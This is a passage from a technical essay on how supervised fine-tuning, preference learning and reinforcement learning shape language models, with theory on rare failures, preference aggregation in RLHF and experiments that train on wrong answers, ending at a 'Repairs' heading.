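demonstrations. For a rate of one in 10,000 that is some multiple of 10,000, the same scale as the estimate for log loss above. A better objective helps the learner generalise from the demonstrations but doesn't make rare failures cheap to remove.

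Learning is even harder when the demonstrator is imperfect. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) proved that the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case then includes a term proportional to $\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, where $\Delta$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner may fall short of the demonstrator. If $\Delta$ is 5 percentage points and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percentage points, the learner needs roughly fifty times as many demonstrations as with a perfect demonstrator. The extra term disappears if the learner may return two answers and only the better one counts. That could suit a programmer who can test both, but it doesn't help someone who asks about bleach and receives one safe answer and one dangerous one.

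### Mistakes and queries

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) makes the contrast between correct examples and feedback more precise. It applies the weighting method to Gold-style languages and shows that, given a finite list of $N$ candidate languages, a learner can produce new strings with at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes in total.

But the last mistake may come very late. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly a million strings in common. The learner can safely output shared strings until they run out. Then it has to choose a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and the adversary can arrange for that choice to be wrong. So a learner can make no mistakes for a million steps and fail on the next. This resembles one kind of rare failure, in which a model has never had to deal with a case where two ways of generalising give different answers.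 Kleinberg and colleagues also found that for infinite lists, a learner that makes few mistakes, on the order of $\log i$ when the true language is number $i$ on the list, has to give up the earlier guarantees about when the last mistake occurs.

In another group of results, the learner can ask whether a string of its choice is valid, which resembles RL more than a fixed set of bad examples does. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that any finite number of such queries does not expand what a learner can eventually generate. With unlimited queries, the learner can generate more and can even identify the true language in any countable collection, which Gold had shown to be impossible from correct examples alone.

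A guarantee that the learner eventually succeeds doesn't limit how many examples it needs. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, found that a few queries can greatly reduce that number. One of their bounds applies to languages recognised by very simple machines, namely automata whose only loops lead from a state back to itself. With a two-letter alphabet, ten candidate languages and at most five states per machine, the upper bound without queries is $2^{41}$ examples, about 2.2 trillion. With five queries it is $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million. These are worst-case figures for toy languages, and no program can compute such a bound for context-free languages, a richer class that includes most programming-language grammars. But the figures suggest that feedback's main advantage is efficiency, even where correct examples alone would eventually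 be enough.

### Errors that compound along an answer

All of these results treat an answer as a single choice, but an early mistake can lead a language model into text unlike any demonstration. The standard estimate of the damage comes from a 2010 analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of imitation learning, the study of machines that copy an expert's actions. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the idea. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and never recovers. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then loses the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

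$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000, a 100-token answer loses half a token on average and a 1,000-token answer loses 48, so making the answer ten times as long makes the loss nearly a hundred times as large.

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, even for a learner that can ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into. Their proof assumes that the learner cannot apply what it learns about one situation to any other, and that it does not know in advance where an action will lead. Neither assumption fits a language model well, because the model uses the same parameters in all situations and writing a token only adds that token to the text.

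Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the first assumption and looked specifically at log loss. Since log loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, minimising it fits complete answers, and not just isolated steps. If the set of models $\Pi$ contains the expert, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the total reward for an answer lies between 0 and $R$, then the shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is at most on the order of

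$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

which doesn't depend on length. If every step earns up to one point, so that $R = H$, growth is linear instead of quadratic. For experts who vary their actions, as human writers do, quadratic growth can come back in this second case, though not when the expert's situation is forgiving enough.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As episodes grew longer, the imitator's shortfall stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. In simplified experiments with text, the shortfall also depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear. They also proved that access to the expert during the learner's own attempts can't improve the worst case without further assumptions, so experiments have to determine whether training on the model's own answers helps in practice.

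These results depend mostly on the condition that $\Pi$ contains the expert. The condition fails when a small model is trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs, a common source of SFT data. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case using the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Even if some model in $\Pi$ is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, log loss can select one whose distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$. For 1,000-token answers ($H = 1{,}000$), if the closest model is at a distance of 0.0001, the selected model can be at a distance of roughly 0.1.

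No other objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid a factor proportional to $H$ in the worst case. A method that compares whole distributions can avoid it using the same demonstrations, so correct demonstrations are sufficient in principle, as in the work of Joshi and colleagues. But Rohatgi and colleagues also showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no computationally efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, even for a simplified class of language models.

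### From a class of problems to a particular model

Most of these theorems concern a learner that must handle every problem in a class, so they are not predictions about a particular model such as Llama or Gemini. Gold's impossibility result, for example, shows that no learner succeeds on every language in certain collections. Any single language is still trivially learnable, by a learner that always guesses that language, and the result does not settle whether a given learner succeeds on the language of interest.

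Johnson (2004) describes how some cognitive scientists argued that if children learn to speak without being told which sentences are wrong, an inborn ability must keep them from adopting too large a language. Many took Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, though Johnson notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. For a language model, pretraining could play the role of the inborn ability. A pretrained model doesn't treat "safe answers only" and "safe answers plus a few dangerous ones" as equally plausible. Its training data also includes warnings about bleach, which are correct sentences that describe incorrect advice. So a model can have plenty of information about bad answers before it is trained on any demonstrations.

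Other assumptions also separate the theorems from practice. Butoi and Cotterell assume that the true language is among the candidates, each string is either valid or not, every language is infinite, the list of candidates is finite, and feedback is truthful. In practice, human raters disagree and make mistakes, and an answer can be acceptable but too long. In the analysis by Bai and colleagues, a single wrong string in the examples makes generation impossible for some collections of languages too large to arrange in a list, whereas real SFT datasets contain many errors and still produce useful models.

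Even the most favourable bounds are too loose to give a failure rate for a real system. Joshi and colleagues point out that a reward function computed by a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32N}$ possible versions. With a billion parameters, their learner could make up to 32 billion mistakes without violating the theorem. It would also have to store a separate weight for every version, which no computer could do. Developers can only find out whether a particular pretrained model needs to see wrong answers, and how many, by training it with and without them.

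## Why demonstrations do not rank competing good qualities

The third part of the claim about SFT concerns answers that are all correct. The short and thorough answers about bleach are both acceptable, so the question is how often a model should give each. Suppose 60% of the people who write demonstrations for that question give the short answer and 40% give the thorough one. For simplicity, this example treats each as a single option and ignores all other answers.

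### What a model learns from a split

Because SFT moves each answer's probability towards its share of the demonstrations, the short answer settles at 60%. If the model gives it with probability $p$, the average loss per demonstration is

$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, where it is 0.67 nats. It rises to 0.98 nats for a model that gives the short answer 90% of the time, and is infinite for one that always gives it. These losses would be the same even if every reader preferred the short answer.

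The proportion of short to thorough answers in the demonstrations doesn't show which kind readers prefer. If most demonstrators wrote short answers, they may have done so because they thought readers would like them, or because the developer paid per answer and thorough answers take longer to write. The dataset would be the same in both cases. One could assume that demonstrators write whatever readers like best, but the data can't establish that.

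Copying the proportions in the demonstrations is also an odd goal because each reader gets only one answer, chosen at random. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that likelihood training pushes models to put probability on all demonstrations, including poor ones. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't state it in half of its answers on the subject.

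Developers can remove the randomness by having the model always pick its most probable next token, as Stiennon and colleagues did in their final evaluations. If the two answers about bleach begin with different words, everyone gets the short one. But this only makes the model always follow the demonstrators' most common habit. If the developer had paid them by the word, the same procedure might have given everyone the thorough answer.

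### From comparisons to a reward gap

Preference data comes from a different task, in which a judge reads two answers and picks one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it formally. Comparing answers may also produce more consistent data than writing them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the developers of Llama 2 credited part of the benefit of preference training to smaller discrepancies between annotators. Judges still disagree fairly often. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, and their hired labellers agreed with them 77% of the time.

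The formula that reward models use to turn such choices into scores is called the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% of judges prefer the short answer. The model then requires

$$\sigma(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{thorough}}) = 0.7, \qquad r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{thorough}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The sign of the gap gives the ranking that the demonstrations lacked, and it could have gone against the demonstrators' habits.

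The gap measures how lopsided the votes are, not how much better the short answer is. Every judge might waver and pick the short answer 70% of the time. Or 40% of judges might prefer it while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose. The gap is 0.85 in both cases, even though nobody in the second case prefers the thorough answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity, in which disagreement may reflect either lasting differences among judges or indifference hidden by a forced choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes give labels without any underlying preference.

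### How far the penalty lets the gap go

RL then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model with its 60/40 split:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

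where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, so DPO has the same optimum given ideal data and a sufficiently flexible model.

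With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the short one by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. They start at $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. At $\beta = 1$ they rise to 3.5, which is a share of 78%. At $\beta = 0.2$ the multiplier is about 69, the odds are about 104 and the share is 99%. The same calculation for other groups of judges gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Short answer's share if 70% of judges prefer it | If 51% prefer it | If 30% prefer it |
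|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 69% | 0.03% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The judges decide which way the model shifts, and they can overrule the demonstrators, as the last column shows. How far it shifts depends on $\beta$, which developers set for other reasons, such as preventing odd text and, in Stiennon and colleagues' case, keeping the output varied. A $\beta$ of about 1.9 would reproduce the judges' 70/30 split, but only because the SFT model started at 60/40.

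Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the 51% case to show that without a penalty, the model always gives the answer that a bare majority prefers. They call the near-total loss of the minority's answer preference collapse. They also show that the penalty can distort the result, even with a perfect reward model, because it carries over the starting model's proportions. If the SFT model gave the short answer 1% of the time and 70% of judges preferred it, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise its share to only 2.3%.

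When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suggest that length is one cause, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a factor below one. Length can explain a gap between two particular answers, but there are many more possible thorough answers than short ones, so thorough answers as a group need not be rare.

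To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the optimum match the judges' shares exactly, 70/30 in this example. Applied directly, the method made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce unnatural text, so they restricted it to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B, the restricted version reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

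Readers may not want a model that matches the judges' proportions. Suppose each reader's taste is fixed, and readers are split the same way as the judges. A model that picks at random in a 70/30 ratio gives readers the answer they prefer 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The figure is 54% for the original 60/40 mixture and 70% for a model that always gives the short answer. This collapsed model therefore pleases the most people, but the other 30% never get the answer they prefer. Matching makes more sense for drink suggestions, one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, because variety is useful there.

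RL with an automatic checker doesn't settle the trade-off either. If both answers pass, they earn the same reward, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both and the optimum leaves them at 60/40 for any $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that the spread of the optimal outputs depends mainly on the penalty strength and on how differences in reward compare with differences in the reference probabilities.

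### Judges who disagree for unrecorded reasons

The 30% of judges who prefer the thorough answer may have a good reason, such as never having heard of chlorine gas. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most students but greatly harms those who need the money.

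Comparisons hide this harm because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the short answer is worth one point more to 70% of readers, and the thorough answer is worth five points more to the other 30%. The thorough answer is then better by 0.8 points on average. If the minority's preference were also worth one point, the short answer would be better by 0.4, but the votes would still be 70 to 30. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking does come out right if the hidden differences add the same kind of noise to every answer. They also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a method that counted strength of feeling would not always be an improvement.

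Standard preference learning gives the higher score to the answer the majority prefers when there are only two, and ranks three or more by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a reward model that can give every answer any score and that learns from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is proportional to the answer's predicted average win rate minus its actual one, so the two are equal at the optimum. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates.

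This can reverse the judges' verdict on length. If we add two versions of the thorough answer padded with repetition, which every judge considers worse than the original, the 70% still like the short answer best and the 30% still like it least.

| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against thorough | Wins against each padded version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |
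| Thorough | 30% | – | 100% | 77% |
| Padded (each) | 30% | 0% | 50% | 27% |

The thorough answer now has the best average, although a majority of judges prefer the short one to each of the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers gives the thorough answer a score about 0.27 higher than the short one's. The reward model would therefore predict that 43% of judges prefer the short answer to the thorough one, when 70% do. The majority could put the short answer first by falsely claiming to prefer the padded versions to the thorough answer, which would lower the thorough answer's average to 30%. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive to misreport preferences as a weakness of the standard method.

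Near-duplicates like these are common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, differing mainly in wording and verbosity. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers have to decide what counts as close. They also note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and the short answer comes first again. *Differential Voting* (2026) found that changing the loss function can change the voting rule too. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO has the same problem because leaving out the separate reward model doesn't settle whose preferences count.

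Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic, judges chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, but on harmless requests it scored the more helpful answer higher only about half the time, no better than chance. The model trained on both halves scored the more helpful answer higher 68% of the time, but it also scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. Its training data did not indicate which instruction the judges had followed for each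 label, so it mixed the two goals in a proportion nobody had chosen.

The researchers then trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores, so these results apply only to reward models.

Asking each judge for more than one comparison would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the kinds of judges and how common each kind is, but one is not. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) proposes keeping conflicting preferences separate during reward model training, and studies the idea with 60 simulated judges who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. But a chatbot that has learned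 all three preferences must still identify which one the current reader has.

### When a style guide has settled the question

Developers can make the choice themselves instead of leaving it to a vote. For example, their style guide for demonstrators might call for short answers to household safety questions unless the user asks for an explanation. If everyone follows the guide, all the demonstrations for the bleach question are short, and the loss is lowest when the short answer's share is 100%. RL with the 70% majority and $\beta = 1$ would have stopped at 78%. The model can also learn the exception, because the prompt shows whether the user asked for an explanation.

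Stiennon and colleagues settled part of the trade-off between length and coverage when they chose their data. They kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, which set the rough length before anyone judged a summary. Within that range, they wrote, judging quality still involved "an arbitrary decision" about length and coverage.

SFT can also teach a model the result of a vote, since log loss does not prevent the model from learning a preference once someone has made the comparison. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists SFT on preferred outputs among the main ways to use preference data. If one randomly chosen judge decides each comparison between the two bleach answers and the winners become demonstrations, the SFT mixture shifts from 60/40 to 70/30. If a large panel decides each comparison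 by majority, practically all the winners are short.

But demonstrations can't replace the comparison. Suppose the style guide has produced consistent 25-word answers that leave out the advice to rinse the surface before switching products. Nobody can tell from these answers whether readers would accept 15 more words to get that advice. Developers can find out by showing judges the 25-word answer next to versions that include the advice at different lengths. If the judges split evenly when the advice adds 15 words, the reward gap is zero, and the judges as a group will accept about 15 extra words to get the advice. A guide that only asks for concise and thorough answers gives demonstrators no such figure, so each has to guess, and the dataset will probably mix short and thorough answers again.

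## Experiments that add wrong answers to training

In most published experiments that compare training with and without wrong answers, adding them helps, but the gain depends heavily on the training method and on how plausible the wrong answers are. Some methods also make good answers less likely.

### Rejected responses that rise with preferred ones

In a pilot study for the ORPO paper, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both kinds of response became more likely during training, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones. They attributed this to log loss, which doesn't penalize rejected responses.

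Log loss does push down everything the training data doesn't demonstrate, so a better explanation is that the two responses have a lot in common. Both continue the same conversation as a chatbot would. As a model that had only learned to predict general text picks up the topic and style, it becomes more likely to write either one.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tested this with six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 preferred responses and regularly measured the probability each model assigned to other texts as answers to 500 of the prompts. Rejected responses, paraphrases of the preferred response and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as training continued. Random strings of words and preferred responses with their words shuffled became less likely from the start.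 The rise that Hong and colleagues saw might therefore have reversed with longer training.

The preferred responses to *other* questions in the training set were the one kind of wrong answer that kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. If so, SFT can create some failures as well as leave others in place.

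The curves show which kinds of text training favours, but not how often the model gives a bad answer. SFT raised the average log-probability of a preferred response from about −130 to −90, but a text with a log-probability of −90 still comes up only about once in $10^{39}$ samples, so the model will practically never write any of the measured responses word for word.

### A separate adapter for wrong answers

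In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) separated the effect of wrong answers from that of right ones. They used Mistral-7B and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (right) and salt water (wrong).

They trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. The first learned from 6,615 questions with their right answers, which is ordinary SFT. The second learned from the same questions, each with a randomly chosen wrong option. It also used log loss, so it learned to give wrong answers. To answer a test question $q$, the combined system scores every option $a$ by

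$$\log \pi_{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $\pi_+$ is the model with the first adapter and $\pi_-$ the model with the second, and picks the option with the highest score. Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a short text.

| Model | ARC: before, after SFT, with both adapters | HellaSwag: before, after SFT, with both adapters |
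|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0%, 66.3%, 81.2% | 83.2%, 84.7%, 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7%, 64.1%, 80.6% | 84.6%, 83.6%, 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2%, 54.9%, 73.2% | 73.1%, 72.5%, 90.7% |

Most of the gain came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, which took only eight more training steps and added nearly 15 points on ARC, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point to SFT. The right answers were hardly necessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first adapter with the original, untrained model. They argue that a model can't learn much science from a few hundred wrong answers, so Mistral must already have had the knowledge to answer correctly but also given a lot of probability to wrong answers that sounded plausible.

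The probabilities fit this account. SFT made right answers more likely and did make wrong answers less likely, but only slightly. This experiment is the closest thing to a test of the ORPO pilot in a larger model. The second adapter, which was fine-tuned without any right answers, made wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely.

Hamdan and Yuret also trained the second adapter on answers to other science questions ("reduce the energy requirements") and on fragments from HellaSwag ("is playing the piano"). Both worked less well than wrong options from the same question, but even the HellaSwag fragments brought accuracy to about 70%, above SFT. Those fragments can't teach the adapter about misconceptions in chemistry, so some of the gain probably comes from the subtraction itself, which cancels whatever makes a phrase likely regardless of the question. The adapter may also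 have learned what the benchmark's wrong options look like, because the same benchmark was used for training and testing.

The larger limitation is that the system only chooses among given options. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the two-adapter design makes it hard to generate text, and they recommend using the system to check answers. It could rank the three answers about bleach if someone supplied them, but that wouldn't stop a chatbot from writing the dangerous one. The errors were also common, since Mistral got 40% of the questions wrong before training.

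### Wrong answers in a model that writes

When a question has only two possible answers, adding the wrong one to training helps almost nothing, because SFT on the right one already trains the model against the only possible mistake. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the smallest GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version once, so these differences may be noise.

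Rejected responses may matter more for open-ended answers, which can go wrong in many ways. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested three versions of the open model *OLMo-2 7B* (before SFT, after SFT and after DPO) for advice that puts warmth ahead of the user's goal. One type of this failure occurred in 52.3% of cases both before and after SFT, then fell to 13.8% after DPO. For another type, most of the improvement came from SFT. This is good evidence that SFT can leave even a very common failure unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses, because SFT and DPO also differ in their data and loss.

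Researchers have tried several ways of adding wrong answers to SFT itself. In 2019 Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. It keeps the log loss on the demonstration and adds a penalty for every token on a list of unwanted ones, such as words the model has just used. If an unwanted token has probability $p$ and logit $z$, the penalty and its slope are

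$$-\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

Unlikelihood training therefore pushes the unwanted token down exactly as hard as SFT on a different token would, and the push is weak once the token is rare. The method is better suited to reducing repetition, where the unwanted word is often the most probable one.

ORPO adds a stronger penalty to log loss, based on the ratio between the odds of the preferred and the rejected response. Hong and colleagues applied it to the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 48.4% of comparisons after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. DPO also trains on rejected responses, so that alone can't explain ORPO's lead.

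Bad answers can be useful even if nobody has labelled them. In discriminative fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues had Mistral-7B produce its own bad answers by telling it that it was an unhelpful assistant. In one version of the method, the loss for a demonstration $y$ is

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers, and the generated answers serve to estimate it. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities sum to one, the second term is zero, and the loss is that of SFT. With a smaller $\tau$, the most probable answers dominate the sum, so the penalty falls mainly on the alternatives that the model is most likely to give.

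Guo and colleagues trained on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs. Averaged over seven benchmarks, SFT scored 61.8, discriminative fine-tuning 62.8, and SFT followed by DPO on the labelled pairs 63.0. Existing preference methods that used the self-generated bad answers scored between 51.4 and 60.1, all below SFT. On this evidence, using wrong answers poorly can lower scores by more than using them well raises them. However, the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, DPO on the labelled pairs beat discriminative fine-tuning.

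Researchers can also keep log loss and change the examples. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes several such approaches. Some researchers train on wrong solutions that a stronger model has corrected. Others train on wrong solutions but mark them as wrong, for instance with a prefix. The model then learns what answers with each label look like, and users can ask for the good kind. One group trained directly on uncorrected wrong reasoning and found that the model generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

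Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, turned a model's mistakes into demonstrations. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers questions about images. When its description of an image contained an error, GPT-4 compared the description with a reference to find the error, then wrote questions and answers that corrected it. For simple images of book covers, a direct comparison with the reference was enough. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new demonstrations were "Is this a travel book?" with the answer yes, and "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer no.

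With 10,000 images from LLaVA's own training collection, this method improved the scores on three hallucination tests by a total of 11.8 points. Further SFT on the reference answers alone improved them by 5.1 points, and three versions of DPO improved them by 1.3 to 9.6 points. Part of the advantage may come from the extra text that GPT-4 wrote. Still, the experiment shows that SFT can use bad answers once someone has found them and written down what is wrong with them. The researchers also report that preference training was still better at reducing the worst sentences and tokens, as we would expect if the claim about rare failures is right.

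### Learning only from failures

In RL, a model can improve a great deal from its failures alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 math problems eight times each, and a program checked the answers. One version of the training only made correct attempts more likely, and another only made incorrect attempts less likely. The table compares these versions with PPO, a standard RL algorithm that learns from both kinds of attempt, and with a simpler method that gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of test problems.

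| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, any of 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, successes at one tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

When the model had a single attempt at each problem, training on successes and training on failures worked about equally well. With many attempts, training on failures worked better, because after training on successes alone the model could no longer solve some problems at all. Training on successes makes other correct solutions less likely, along with the wrong ones. Once the model no longer fails, training on failures stops changing it.

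The result for Qwen3-4B was more lopsided. With the model's built-in reasoning mode switched off, training on failures alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the mode on. Training on successes alone did not improve the score.

This experiment, like Hamdan and Yuret's, depends on a model that already knows a lot. Zhu, Xia and colleagues say that penalising failures refines existing knowledge and doesn't introduce new behaviour. Failures were also common, as in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B failing more than a third of the time at first.

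### The squeezing effect

Training a model to make wrong answers less likely can also make good answers less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the preferred response starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1. If they fall to 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio rises from 4 to 200 and the loss falls, even though the preferred response is now half as likely.

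Ren and Sutherland explained that the lost probability goes mostly to the answer that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. For example, suppose a model gives a good answer A a probability of 0.90, another good answer B 0.09 and a bad answer C 0.01. Training directly against C lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the others by their own probabilities, 0.90 and 0.09. After one step of size 1, A has 0.956, B 0.043 and C 0.002. B has lost more than half its probability, although it appeared in no training example. The effect is worst when the bad answer is already unlikely and one alternative has most of the probability. If the three answers had started at 0.50, 0.09 and 0.41, the same step would have left B almost unchanged, at 0.086.

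DPO also trains the model to make the preferred response more likely, which would prevent this if the two responses competed for the same next token. But after the first word where the responses differ, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the two effects no longer cancel out for the other tokens. When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO, none of the responses they tracked became more likely. Instead, the log-probability of the model's own top choices for each next token rose from −113 to −63. They suggest this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after too much DPO.

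Squeezing matters a lot for rare failures because DPO's big advantage over SFT comes from pairs whose rejected answer is a very unlikely failure, and these pairs also cause the most squeezing. How harmful squeezing is depends on whether the model's favourite answer is bad. If the favourite answer about bleach is the short, correct one, squeezing makes the chatbot safer but its answers somewhat less varied.

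Other kinds of model show similar effects. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that handle images to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from good ones. Near misses therefore seem to be the better choice, and they also taught Hamdan and Yuret's system the most. In speech synthesis, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) found that DPO lowered the likelihood of every expert example in its test set, while two methods that score the preferred and rejected outputs separately raised it for 99.8% and 96.0% of them. Ren extended the analysis to RL with GRPO, where penalties on wrong answers can also hold back the likelihood of right ones, and proposed sparing the tokens responsible.

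### Repairs

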